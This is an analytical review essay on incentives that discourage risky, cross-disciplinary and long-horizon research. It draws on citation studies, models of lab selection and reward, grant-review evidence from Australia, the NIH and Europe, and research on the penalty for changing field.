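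These percentages probably overstate how repetitive the research was, because they count links instead of projects. An article that mentions ten chemicals contributes 45 links, and 44 of them may be routine even if the article reports an original finding. The trend is more informative. Untried links rose from 22 for every known one in 1983 to 188 in 2008, yet the mix of strategies barely changed. Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists were increasingly focusing on established knowledge. They believe scientists were missing opportunities even if the overwhelming majority of untried pairs were not worth investigating, but a network of chemicals mentioned together cannot show how many pairs were worthwhile.

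Foster and colleagues then asked whether riskier work paid. Articles containing only repeated links received 8.38 citations on average. Articles with at least one new link but no new chemical received 11.00, and those with a new chemical received 12.90. But these averages include only projects that led to a publication. For a scientist who wants as many citations as possible, a new link is worth pursuing if

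(chance of publishing) × 11.00 > (chance of publishing a repeat) × 8.38.

So to match the repeat's expected citations, a project with a new link must be at least 76 per cent as likely to succeed, and one with a new chemical at least 65 per cent as likely. Foster and colleagues doubt that real projects meet these thresholds, and conclude that the extra citations do not make up for the extra risk. They could not check this because failed projects leave no abstracts, so their conclusion combines measured citation averages with a guess about success rates.

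Winners of any of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry took the risk of introducing new chemicals more often than typical authors did. To Foster and colleagues, this suggests that scientists gamble as much as they do because they hope for exceptional recognition. That hope gives little encouragement to someone working on a question that no prize committee follows. The chemists studied could also usually test in the laboratory whether a new idea was right. The study therefore measures their appetite for fairly ordinary risks within established disciplines and does not cover speculative questions.

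### Rewards when nobody can see effort

*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) offers a reason why scientists might not want more credit for risky work that succeeds, although this is an obvious remedy for their caution. A researcher who has published nothing may have tried something difficult and been unlucky, or she may have done very little. Her immediate colleagues probably know which, but her career depends on scientists elsewhere, who see only her publications. Unless they give more credit to people with results, nobody has a professional reason to work hard, but this extra credit penalizes everyone whose risky project failed.

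Their paper includes a numerical example in which a researcher chooses her levels of risk, r, and effort, e, each between 0 and 1. Her chance of getting a publishable result is e(1 − r), and the average value of such a result is r, so risky projects fail more often but are worth more when they succeed. On average she produces er(1 − r), which is highest, at 0.25, when she makes full effort and sets r at 0.5. Her utility from a reward w is √w − 0.1e², where the square root means she prefers a steady income to a gamble with the same average and the second term is the burden of effort. The total reward available to researchers equals the total value of what they produce.

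If every publication earned the same reward, researchers would set r at 0, because risk would only reduce their chance of publishing. Their publications would then be worth nothing. The reward therefore has to increase with the value of the result. The first two rows of the table apply two simple rules of this kind to the example. The third row is Gross and Bergstrom's benchmark, in which everyone can see how much effort each researcher makes and how much risk they take.

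| Reward | Risk chosen | Average value produced | Researcher's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the value of the result | 0.33 | 0.222 | 0.24 |
| In proportion to the square of its value | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.15 |
| Equal pay for everyone who takes the agreed effort and risk | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.40 |

Researchers produce the most under the second rule, but they are worse off than under the first, because half of them receive nothing and a lucky few receive a great deal. Gross and Bergstrom calculate which rule researchers would choose for themselves from all those that never give a smaller reward for a better result. Under that rule, researchers produce about 0.203, roughly 19 per cent below the maximum. Because scientists largely decide among themselves what deserves credit, Gross and Bergstrom expect them to settle on a similar rule. An outside planner could impose a harsher one,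 but would have to ask scientists which discoveries were valuable.

The model offers a possible explanation for caution, but it includes no data to show how much caution it explains. Gross and Bergstrom prove their result only for the case where effort affects the chance of publishing but not the value of what is published. Researchers also choose too little risk in a second example, where effort affects both, but there is no general proof. All the researchers in the model are alike and each has one project, whereas real scientists can combine risky projects with safe ones and often salvage something from a failure. James Evans, who co-wrote the chemistry study, wants funders to make this easier. In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, he suggests rewarding whole groups, as Bell Labs once did, or funding individuals rather than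 specific projects, so that they can spread risk across their own portfolios. More risk is not always better, however. A scientist commenting on another of Evans's papers told Inside Science that step-by-step progress may sometimes matter more than disruptive innovation.

Long-horizon questions make it even harder to tell bad luck from idleness, since a diligent researcher may retire before producing a result to judge. The model probably understates the difficulty, because it assumes that peers can tell how valuable a result is once they see it. It also covers only rewards for finished work. Gross and Bergstrom have written elsewhere about grant review, where peers judge a project before it begins.

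### Laboratories that found more laboratories

Conservative research could also spread without any scientist deciding to be cautious. O'Connor's *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) models laboratories as evolving much as organisms do. Laboratories differ in strategy, successful ones train more future laboratory heads, and those heads copy the strategy they learned. She adapted Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath's simulation of how unreliable research methods spread.

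The simulation starts with 100 laboratories, each equally likely to be conservative or risk-taking. A conservative laboratory succeeds 80 per cent of the time and earns one unit of credit for each success. A risk-taking laboratory earns more per success, from 2 to 20 units depending on the run, but succeeds less often. Each risk-taking laboratory has its own success rate, drawn at random from a distribution in which low rates are common. In one typical setting, no risk-taking laboratory succeeds more than 18 per cent of the time, and nearly a third never succeed at all.

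In each round, the laboratories first do research and add any credit they earn to their running totals. The program then picks a random sample of laboratories and closes the oldest. It picks a second sample of the same size, and the laboratory in it with the most credit founds a replacement that follows the same strategy. O'Connor ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 rounds each for every combination of settings.

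Conservative laboratories did not always take over when they earned more credit on average. When a risky success was worth 10 units, risk-taking laboratories averaged about 0.5 units per round and conservative ones 0.8, yet the two strategies took over equally often. At nearly 16 units the averages were equal, and risk-taking took over every time. This happened because only laboratories near the top in credit started new ones, and risk-taking laboratories' earnings varied far more. At 10 units per success, a risk-taking laboratory that succeeds 18 per cent of the time earns 1.8 per round, more than twice as much as a conservative one. Many other risk-taking laboratories earn nothing, but they would rarely have started new ones anyway.

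For the same reason, risk-taking took over more often when O'Connor increased the size of the samples, so that a laboratory had to beat more rivals to found another. This result counts against Stanford's suggestion that competition for posts makes science more conservative. O'Connor does not treat the matter as settled, because young scientists often have only a few years to publish enough to get a job, which the simulation leaves out. Competition could therefore make individual scientists more cautious while favouring the laboratories that took risks and succeeded.

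In O'Connor's model, conservative laboratories did better when success at risky work was hard to pass on. An economist who models how households bargain can teach a reasonably bright student to do the same. Einstein's students could learn to attempt ambitious theories, but they could not count on matching his results. The model represents this with a probability, t, that a new risk-taking laboratory inherits its parent's success rate. Otherwise it draws a new rate, which will usually be low. When a risky success was worth 7 units, conservative laboratories tended to dominate at low values of t, and risk-taking became more common as t rose. This is because when success rates are inherited, the best risk-taking laboratories produce others like themselves, and risky research gradually becomes less risky.

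A large enough reward can overcome this handicap. When t was zero, meaning new laboratories inherited none of their parents' success, risk-taking held its own at a reward of 10 units and always won at nearly 16. Conservatism therefore spreads in the simulation if risky successes are hard to repeat and their rewards are too small to compensate.

O'Connor presents this as a demonstration of how conservatism could arise, and does not estimate any of these quantities for a real discipline. Her examples make it plausible that conservative success is easier to pass on, but they don't establish it. The model also assumes that laboratories never change strategy. Still, if she is right, cross-disciplinary questions may be at a particular disadvantage. A scientist who makes progress by combining several disciplines can teach her students to try the same, but they may need her unusual training to succeed,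 and then a department willing to hire them.

### AI tools and the range of topics

Research strategies that come with software may be among the easiest to pass on. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), since accepted by *Nature*, examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences. It used a language model to identify 310,957 papers that applied AI methods, most of them from before the current generation of chatbots. Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers per year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

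Papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics, however. Hao and colleagues turned each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how much of that space random batches of papers covered. Median coverage was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. Scientists seemed to use AI mainly where data were plentiful, and neither the popularity of a topic nor its priority for funders made much difference.

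The 4.63 per cent narrowing is a difference between AI papers and other papers, not a change in science as a whole. AI papers were only 0.75 per cent of the total, so the overall range of science could have stayed the same or grown. Papers that share a method also share some vocabulary, which may place them closer together than their subjects warrant. A scientist who chooses a topic because it has plenty of good data isn't necessarily avoiding risk, but will seldom end up studying speculative questions.

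Newer tools might strengthen this tendency. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) argues that automation lets researchers adapt faster to whatever gets work published, and that exploratory work is particularly vulnerable because its importance can be hard to establish in advance. Hao and colleagues found a similar narrowing in their data on generative AI, but describe the result as preliminary.

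## What grant review does to cross-disciplinary and risky proposals

After specialists score a round of grant proposals, the funder usually pays for the highest-ranked ones until the money runs out. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) report in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* that the NIH funds fewer than one application in six, and that applicants later abandon a third to a half of rejected projects. If reviewers mark down proposals that combine disciplines or take risks, some researchers will drop questions they had already chosen to work on.

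### From field code to ranking

In *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, Bammer (2016) describes her research on whether prescribing pharmaceutical heroin to people dependent on the drug was feasible. The project needed demographers to estimate the number of users, philosophers to assess the ethics and economists to predict the effect on the illicit market. It also had to address police concern about a "honeypot effect", presumably meaning that the scheme would draw users to the area. A grant proposal for such a project could face difficulties at several stages.

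Applicants typically start by saying which field they are in. The Australian Research Council (ARC), for example, had 1,238 field codes, and applicants had to choose at least one and state what percentage of the project belonged to each. The funder then assigns the proposal to a committee. At the NIH, most go to standing committees with names such as "Atherosclerosis and Vascular Inflammation". The reviewers will know the subject if the proposal fits one of these committees, but if it spans several disciplines, each may know only part of it.

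Referees also apply different standards. According to *How qualitative criteria can improve the assessment process of interdisciplinary research proposals*, each expert's implicit ideas about quality come from their own discipline. Bammer warns that specialists may find their part of a project pedestrian even when the whole depends on it. In the heroin research, only the economists did work that was ground-breaking in their own discipline, and no discipline had been paying attention to the honeypot effect. For *Partial and particularistic*, Oxley (2025) observed many grant panels and interviewed their members. She reports that individual assessments were partial and tended toward "cognitive particularism", roughly the favouring of the kind of research one does oneself.

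Finally, the funder combines the scores. *Choose Your Moments* says that agencies typically use a simple average, which hurts proposals that divide opinion. Suppose three referees give an unusual project 9, 9 and 4, and a conventional one 8, 8 and 7. The conventional project wins by 7.7 to 7.3, although two of the three referees preferred the unusual one. Scientists might not choose this rule themselves, since biomedical researchers in an experiment for the same paper systematically preferred to fund projects on which reviewers disagreed. The applicant also usually cannot answer the referee who gave her a 4. Grant review tends to have a single round, according to *Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review*, whereas journals usually let authors revise and resubmit.

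### Success rates in Australia

Any of these stages could disadvantage cross-disciplinary proposals, but this is hard to check because funders rarely release data on the proposals they reject. The ARC released such data to Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, whose paper *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (2016) analyses all 18,476 proposals to the ARC's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. The programme supports fundamental research in every discipline, including the arts, through one national competition each year.

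Bromham and colleagues gave each proposal a score for interdisciplinary distance (IDD), using a measure of biodiversity called phylogenetic species evenness. By this measure, a nature reserve is more diverse if its species are distantly related and similarly abundant. They replaced the species with field codes, the abundances with the applicants' percentages, and the evolutionary tree with the official classification of research fields, which groups similar codes together. For a proposal with n codes, the measure amounts to

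IDD = (sum of 2 × p_i × p_j × d_ij over all pairs of codes) / (1 − 1/n),

where p_i and p_j are the shares of two codes, and d_ij is the distance between them in the classification, from 0 to 1. A proposal split equally between two fields at the maximum distance scores 1. If the split is 90 to 10, the score falls to 0.36, and if the split is equal but the fields are only half as far apart, it is 0.5. A proposal with one code scores 0.

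The more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the less likely the ARC was to fund it. The fitted line is

logit(success) = −1.355 − 0.403 × IDD,

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. This gives a success rate of about 20.5 per cent for a proposal in a single field, 17.4 per cent at an IDD of 0.5, and 14.7 per cent at the maximum. The most interdisciplinary proposals were therefore about 28 per cent less likely to succeed than the least interdisciplinary.

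The result held when Bromham and colleagues controlled for the year, the number of codes, the primary field, the number of chief investigators and the type of institution. Large teams do not explain it, because proposals with more investigators did slightly better. Interdisciplinary proposals also did worse in nearly all fields. If a project simply had the average success rate of its component fields, collaboration would have helped applicants from the less successful ones. Proposals that used words such as "interdisciplinary" in their titles or summaries also did worse.

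Cross-disciplinary proposals fared worse with this funder, but none of these controls measures how good the proposals were, so the data cannot show why. Reviewers may have been unfair to interdisciplinary work or unable to judge it. The proposals may also have been weaker, since collaborators from different disciplines must spend time developing a shared language and may end up with a less focused plan. Bromham and colleagues leave the cause open, and Bammer takes both possibilities seriously. The data also don't measure whether a question was speculative or how long it would take to answer.

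### Funders that show no penalty

Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy surveyed earlier work in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (2025) and found only one earlier study that directly observed how interdisciplinary proposals fared in review. That study, *Conditions that do or do not disadvantage interdisciplinary research proposals* (Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo, 2022), examined COST, a European funder of research networks that evaluates proposals without disciplinary panels. Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo explain in Information Matters' *Not the uglier version of anyone giving fair chances to interdisciplinary research* (2022) that a proposal's degree of interdisciplinarity did not affect its score, whatever the disciplines of the proposal or its reviewers. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy's own data, on manuscripts sent to journals, show small effects in both directions.

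Seeber and colleagues' result suggests that disciplinary panels cause some of the penalty. But the ARC pays for research projects and COST pays for scientists to work together, so the two funders probably attract different proposals. A better test would be to send the same proposals through both kinds of review.

*Applicants as reviewers*, a 2026 evaluation, studied a system in which applicants score one another's proposals. In an interdisciplinary call, Open Up, reviewers from outside a proposal's discipline scored it slightly higher than reviewers from within it. The difference was minimal, though unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011). People who apply to an interdisciplinary scheme may be unusually sympathetic to such work, so an ordinary panel might behave differently.

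Some funders have created separate panels for interdisciplinary proposals. The *Instruction Clip* that FWO, the Flemish research funder, made for its reviewers describes a panel that covers all scientific domains and that applicants choose themselves. The panel receives three outside reviews of each proposal instead of two, and interdisciplinarity counts for 20 per cent of the score. This criterion gives some explicit credit for breadth, but whether it raises an applicant's chances depends on the panel's budget and the number of applicants.

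Researchers who work across disciplines can also do well in the long run. In Britain, those who won grants from at least two of the seven national research councils between 2006 and 2010 went on to win more and larger grants from 2011 to 2018 than matched researchers funded by only one. The 709 pairs were matched on institution, previous grants and research performance. The researchers with broader funding did better even though such researchers' papers tend to attract fewer citations at first.

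The British result is compatible with the Australian one because the British records omit rejected proposals. The researchers with broader funding may have applied more often and failed more often. They had also all won grants from two councils already, so their experience is weak evidence about the prospects of someone whose first cross-disciplinary proposal fails. None of this evidence separates speculative or long-horizon questions from other cross-disciplinary work.

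### Random reviewers at a medical school

Sending the same proposal to different kinds of reviewers helps separate the reviewers' behaviour from the proposal's quality. Boudreau and colleagues did this in a competition they helped run at a research-intensive American medical school. The competition asked for ideas about endocrine-related disease and drew 150 single-author proposals of about six pages each. The 12 best won $2,500 each, and their ideas would shape a later competition for $1 million in grants.

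The school recruited 142 of its own researchers as evaluators. About a third had published on the disease area, a third had only co-authored with someone who had, and a third had no connection with it. Each evaluator received 15 randomly chosen proposals, which made 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. They rated each proposal from 1 to 10 on its likely impact on disease care, patients or research.

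A librarian labelled every proposal with standard medical keywords, and Boudreau and colleagues compared these with the keywords on each evaluator's papers. The evaluators furthest from a proposal's subject scored it about 0.86 points higher than the closest evaluators, after allowing for differences between proposals and evaluators. Evaluators were assigned to proposals at random, so this is good evidence that closeness itself lowered the scores.

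Outsiders judged proposals more generously than insiders did, which conflicts with the simple complaint that outsiders punish what they do not understand. The insiders' severity did not increase sharply for the closest proposals, or for those that were both close and highly novel, as it might have if they were holding back competitors. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts simply notice more faults. If so, a cross-disciplinary proposal might benefit from referees who know only part of its subject.

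That conclusion calls for caution. All the evaluators were medical researchers, so their fields were much closer together than, say, medicine and philosophy. Real committees also discuss proposals and often know who wrote them. Boudreau and colleagues mention a study of NIH committees by Li that points in the opposite direction, since it found that proposals citing a committee member were more likely to be funded.

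Boudreau and colleagues also measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. In their main analysis, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. But at low levels of novelty, a little more raised the score, and the penalty came mostly from the most novel fifth.

This evidence is weaker because researchers cannot randomly assign novelty to proposals. Boudreau and colleagues used only the 689 pairs for which they had full information about the applicant, and controlled for the topic, the applicant's publications and citations, and the proposal's length and format. They concede that highly novel ideas may really be less promising on average. Their measure only partly captures cross-disciplinarity, since a new pair of keywords may connect two disciplines or two neighbouring topics within one.

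### When reviewers see a risk

Novelty and risk are easy to confuse. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) gives the example of the hypothesis that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which was highly novel and doubted by many doctors but fairly straightforward to test. A project based on a familiar idea can also be likely to fail.

In *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) asked reviewers to score proposals based on mock comments from a colleague, and varied the risks and weaknesses that the comments described. The risks predicted the scores more strongly than the strengths did. Real differences in the proposals cannot explain this, because Gallo and Schmaling wrote the comments themselves. But lowering a score because a project may fail is not necessarily bias, since a lower chance of success does make a project less valuable. The reviewers' own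 tolerance for risk did not predict their scores, so recruiting bolder reviewers might make little difference.

Azoulay and Greenblatt looked for a similar effect in real decisions. They examined 103,164 funding periods between 1980 and 2015 under the NIH's main type of research grant, after each of which the scientist could compete for a renewal. They calculated four measures of risk from the papers the grant had produced and compared renewal rates for the riskiest and least risky tenths.

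| Measure of risk | How it works | Drop in renewal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Gap in citation rank between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 points |
| Disruption | How far later papers cite the grant's most disruptive paper without citing its references | 11.1 points |
| Pivoting | Share of keyword pairs that are new compared with the scientist's previous five years | 6.9 points |
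| Standing out | Share of keyword pairs absent from the proposals of other scientists funded through the same committee | 4.0 points |

The grants that were riskiest on the disruption measure were about 24 per cent less likely to be renewed. Azoulay and Greenblatt regard their estimates as a lower bound, because they could study only projects that had already won a grant.

However, the measures describe what happened during the grant, while the committee was supposed to judge a plan for the next one. On the first measure, a grant counts as risky partly because one of its papers did badly, and a committee that doesn't dislike risk might still hold that paper against the scientist.

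Azoulay and Greenblatt also suggest that the penalty is too large. It was steeper for inexperienced scientists and in novel areas, where they think funders have the most reason to tolerate risk because the value of success is hard to predict. Patents also cited the papers that risky grants produced after renewal more often than those from renewed safe grants. This could mean that committees reject good risky projects, or that they renew only the best risky projects, in which case the rejected ones may not have deserved the money.

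The committees renewed novel grants more often than others, so it is too simple to say that grant reviewers dislike new ideas. But an earlier review, *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, had concluded that peer review is "probably anti-innovation", and the medical school experiment seemed to support this. The findings may be compatible if the most novel ideas fail to win a first grant and so never come up for renewal. They may also differ because the two papers measure novelty differently.

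None of this work directly examines speculative questions. A project can be risky without being speculative, because it can have a clear test that it will probably fail. Azoulay and Greenblatt also excluded grants that led to no publications, which would leave out some of the projects most likely to resemble speculative research.

### Reviewing a plan and reviewing a result

Reviewers may turn down risky proposals even if they are completely rational and unbiased. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) attributes this to reviewers having to predict a proposal's outcome using their own beliefs. The paper is about which questions scientists choose to study, and is separate from Gross and Bergstrom's model of hidden effort.

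In the model, a study is valuable if it changes what people believe. Its expected value is the average value of the changes in belief that its possible outcomes would cause, weighted by the probability of each outcome. A scientist thinking about publication uses her own probabilities, because she expects reviewers to see whatever result she gets. Reviewers of a grant proposal have no result to see, so they use their own probabilities.

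For a simple case, suppose an experiment will settle whether a claim is true. The scientist gives the claim a probability of p and her peers give it r. In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, a change in belief is worth the square of the change in probability. If the claim turns out to be true, her peers move from r to 1, and if false, from r to 0. The expected values are then

for the scientist, planning to publish: p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

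for reviewers of the plan: r(1 − r)² + (1 − r)r² = r(1 − r).

If a researcher is certain that a claim is true and her peers give it only a 10 per cent chance, she expects the published result to be worth 0.81 to them. They expect it to be worth 0.09, because they think the experiment will probably confirm what they already believe. If everyone, including her, gives another claim a 50 per cent chance, they all expect a test of it to be worth 0.25. She would therefore rather publish on the first claim, but a proposal to test the second is more likely to win her a grant.

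Real experiments are rarely so decisive. When Gross and Bergstrom allow for noisy results in their model, scientists who want to publish avoid claims that their peers have almost ruled out, because those peers would dismiss a surprising result as a fluke. The scientists do best by testing claims that their peers doubt but have not ruled out. Proposal reviewers still prefer questions on which opinion is evenly balanced.

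How highly reviewers rate a proposal also depends on whose beliefs they consider. Gross and Bergstrom imagine a definitive test for life on Mars in a field where 70 per cent of scientists are convinced there is none and 30 per cent are convinced there is. The test is worth 1 to a scientist whose mind it changes and 0 to one whose mind it doesn't. If reviewers consider only what they would learn themselves, they all value the test at 0, because each expects it to confirm what they already believe. If they consider what their colleagues would learn, the majority value it at 0.3, the share of scientists whose minds they expect it to change, and the minority value it at 0.7, for an average of 0.42.

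Gross and Bergstrom speculate that reviewers far from a topic are more likely to rely on their own beliefs because they don't know where the specialists disagree. That would hurt cross-disciplinary proposals, although the outside reviewers at the medical school, who were generous, showed no sign of it.

The model describes incentives and does not show that risky plans deserve more money. The scientist who is certain of an unpopular claim may be wrong, in which case the reviewers' low estimate was better. The model also assumes that her confidence does not influence them, but a real applicant can include preliminary results and arguments in her proposal. And it compares questions of equal importance, while reviewers might well fund a proposal they think is unlikely to succeed if success would matter enough.

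Gross and Bergstrom's model implies, though they do not say so, that if no affordable study of a speculative question can change anyone's beliefs by much, the work has little value to reviewers either before or after it is done. Reviewing finished work would then help people with surprising results, but not people whose results are bound to be inconclusive.

### How applicants and funders respond

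Applicants can adapt their proposals to the review process before any reviewer sees them. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* compared work under five project grants with work under three Spinoza prizes, which reward Dutch scientists for past work. The grant projects contained some risky elements, but never at their core, so those elements could fail without endangering the rest of the project. In interviews, the scientists attributed this to the highly selective review of proposals. With only eight cases, the study cannot establish how common the practice is.

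A larger survey, which Gross and Bergstrom cite, asked scientists who had received rapid COVID-19 funding from the Fast Grants programme what they would do if their current level of funding were steady and unconstrained. Seventy-eight per cent said they would change their research "a lot", and 44 per cent said they would pursue hypotheses that others considered unlikely. The question was hypothetical, so their actual behaviour might change less. Still, the answers suggest that counting rejected proposals misses part of the effect, because scientists may never submit proposals for many unusual projects.

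Funders have tried to make exceptions for risky research, mostly on a small scale. In 2021 the NIH made 106 awards under programmes for high-risk, high-reward research. According to Azoulay and Greenblatt, these made up 1.4 per cent of its comparable grants by number and 1.8 per cent by value. From 1990 to 2006, the US National Science Foundation let its staff award small exploratory grants without outside review. The Good Science Project, a newsletter on science policy, cites this programme to warn that staff may hesitate to use such freedom because they have come to see peer review as essential to science.

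### The missing evidence on long horizons

None of these studies measures whether reviewers penalize questions that will take decades to answer. IDD records how far apart the fields are, the keyword measures record unusual combinations, and the risk measures record how a grant's papers turned out. To test this directly, researchers might ask reviewers to score pairs of proposals that differ only in how long the question would take to answer. Azoulay and Greenblatt mention the view that competition for grants pushes scientists toward quick results, but they do not test it.

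They report that 20.8 per cent of the papers in their sample that acknowledged an NIH grant came out more than a year after the grant ended, usually too late for the committee that decided on renewal. This happened in biomedical research that had already won funding and was producing publications. A scientist whose question will take thirty years to answer would need to win several renewals based on intermediate results.

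## What researchers lose by changing field

When a question has no department of its own, nobody takes a doctorate in it, so the first people to work on it trained in something else and must spend less time in a field where they already have skills and readers. If they lose little by moving, researchers could take up a neglected question soon after someone points it out, but if they lose a lot, it may stay neglected even though many people consider it important.

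*Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) modelled how 2,094 high-energy physicists shifted their attention between research areas from 2000 to 2019. Physicists with more varied knowledge and contacts tended to shift more. A community's ability to adapt therefore depends on how knowledge is distributed among its members, and a community of narrow specialists may have few people who could easily take up a new question.

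### Measuring a pivot

A pivot is a move by a researcher into work far from their earlier publications. Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, which *Nature* published in 2025, measured pivots in 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015. They compared the journals that each new paper cites with the journals that its author had cited over the previous three years:

pivot size = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

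where a and b are the two lists of citation counts. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 0 if the two lists have no journal in common.

Suppose a chemist's recent papers cited journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times, and her new paper cites journal B 6 times and journal C 8 times. Only journal B is on both lists, so the numerator is 40 × 6 = 240. As vectors, the lists have lengths √(30² + 40²) = 50 and √(6² + 8²) = 10. The similarity is 240/(50 × 10) = 0.48, and the pivot size is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52.

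Three researchers who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the scale. One who had studied the MERS coronavirus and bat viruses had a pivot size of 0.18. Another, who had worked on immune responses to HIV and influenza vaccines, had a pivot size of 0.51. A third, who went from modelling urban crime to forecasting the spread of the epidemic, had one of 0.95.

Hill and colleagues count a paper as a hit if it is in the top 5 per cent for citations in its field and year. According to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* (2025), 7.4 per cent of papers with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. The trend was similar for patents.

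Part of that gap reflects differences between the researchers who make large pivots and those who make small ones. Physics World reports that among a researcher's own papers, low-pivot work was "2.1% more likely" to be a hit and high-pivot work 1.8% less likely. These must be percentage points, because the supplement to the *Nature* paper estimates that a researcher's chance of a hit falls by 4.1 percentage points as pivot size goes from 0 to 1. When the comparison is not limited to each researcher's own papers, the same data give a fall of 7.5 points, so differences between researchers account for nearly half of it. With the smaller fall, a researcher whose papers are normally hits 5 per cent of the time would have a hit rate of about 7 per cent for the most familiar work and 3 per cent for the most distant.

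### Reputation, luck and expertise

Readers in the new area may not know the author, which could explain the penalty. Hill and colleagues tested this by comparing papers that the same researcher had published in the same journal, where the audience should be much the same. The penalty fell from 4.1 points to 3.1. Comparing papers in the same field, but not necessarily the same journal, did not reduce it.

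Reputation therefore seems to explain some but not most of the penalty. The 26 per cent figure is a rough guide, because a paper's quality affects where it appears. If newcomers write weaker papers and end up in weaker journals, a comparison within journals hides part of that weakness and makes reputation look more important than it is. On the other hand, readers of a broad journal may still favour names they know from their own specialty.

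Citation counts also leave out work that never reaches a journal. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints (papers posted online before publication) from 2015 to 2018. Almost all of the lowest-pivot preprints were published within five years, compared with about two thirds of the highest-pivot ones. If the same were true of research generally, counting the unpublished papers would lower the hit rate for the largest pivots from 2.2 to about 1.5 per cent. The data don't show whether editors rejected the missing papers or the authors gave up on them.

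Large pivots did not offset these odds with a greater chance of an extraordinary paper. Low-pivot papers were three to seven times as likely as high-pivot ones to rank in the top tier, at every threshold from the top 10 per cent to the top 0.1 per cent, and the relative gap was wider at the higher thresholds.

Researchers may change direction because they have run out of good ideas, in which case their papers would have done badly anyway. To check this, Hill and colleagues looked at researchers who had an outside reason to move. They compared 18,505 people who had cited someone else's paper at least twice before it was retracted with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the affected researchers' average pivot size rose by 0.037 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points.

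This is better evidence that changing field hurts researchers, but it cannot show by how much. If the pivots caused the whole decline, going from 0 to 1 on the pivot scale would cut the hit rate by about 19 points, more than four times the estimate from researchers' ordinary pivots. People who have to move may do worse than people who choose to. Retractions may also hurt them in other ways, such as by removing a result that their remaining work relied on.

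Hill and colleagues attribute the penalty largely to the real difficulty of working without expertise. High-pivot papers tend to combine journals that few other papers cite together, but they lack the base of conventional combinations that most highly cited papers have. Dashun Wang, one of the study's leaders, told Physics World that researchers who pivot should try anchoring their work in the conventions of the old field or the new one. This is sensible advice for a physicist entering biology, but less useful for someone whose new question has no field, because there are no conventions to learn and no established scholars to teach them.

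Staying put can also reduce a researcher's impact if the field changes quickly. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found that machine-learning researchers who kept to their earlier directions published more, but their work had less impact after 2013, as deep learning took over. This qualifies the general pattern, although researchers who moved into deep learning were joining a growing field with plenty of people to cite them.

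### What citations cannot show

A hit rate measures attention from people who are already publishing. If a question is below its entry threshold, few people are available to cite a paper on it, however good the paper is. The pivot penalty may therefore reflect both the difficulty of unfamiliar work and the small size of the new audience. A researcher who moved would suffer from both, but only the difficulty implies that the work is worse.

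Citation counts can also miss a pivot's benefits to other people. For example, a newcomer may introduce a method in an obscure paper, and specialists may then develop it in famous ones. A review of the pivot study in The Unjournal (2025), which publishes evaluations of research, praised the data but raised the concern that the study left some benefits of pivoting unexplored. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the results. Hill and colleagues found similar penalties when they counted citations over two, five and ten years, so a short delay in recognition probably doesn't explain them. Ten years is still too short to judge work on a question that will take thirty years to answer.

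The study's main measure compares each paper with its author's work from only the previous three years. A researcher who changes field and stays there will soon be citing the same journals from one paper to the next, so her later papers will count as small pivots. The measured penalty therefore applies mainly to researchers who have just entered a new field. Wang likewise describes changing direction as a disadvantage "at least initially". Comparing each paper with all of its author's earlier work also shows a penalty, but neither comparison measures how pivoters' whole careers turn out.

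### Moving to study COVID-19

Almost everybody wanted answers about COVID-19 in 2020, but hardly any researchers had studied it. Hill and colleagues searched titles and abstracts and found 95,500 papers on the subject from that year. Researchers moved into it from many fields and often worked with people they had never published with. COVID-19 papers averaged 1.5 more authors than was typical in their fields, an increase of 28 per cent.

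Many of these researchers moved without waiting for a grant, or at least without acknowledging one. Papers with large pivots were generally less likely to name a funder, and COVID-19 papers were less likely to name one than other papers with pivots of the same size. A grant panel that marks down unfamiliar work can therefore slow a move without preventing it, if researchers can start with the salaries and equipment they already have.

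The penalty still held for COVID-19 research. The papers were too new to have many citations, so Hill and colleagues estimated each one's impact from its journal, using the share of the journal's papers from 2000 to 2019 that had become hits. COVID-19 papers scored higher than other papers, but the further their authors had moved from their earlier work, the lower the expected impact. This remained true after accounting for team size, new collaborators, funding and the authors' earlier success.

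Larger pivots went with lower expected impact in 89.5 per cent of fields for non-COVID papers published in 2020, but in only 59.5 per cent of fields for COVID-19 papers. Some of those fields had as few as 20 COVID-19 papers, so chance could account for part of the difference. Journal editors may also have wanted work on the pandemic badly enough to overlook the authors' inexperience.

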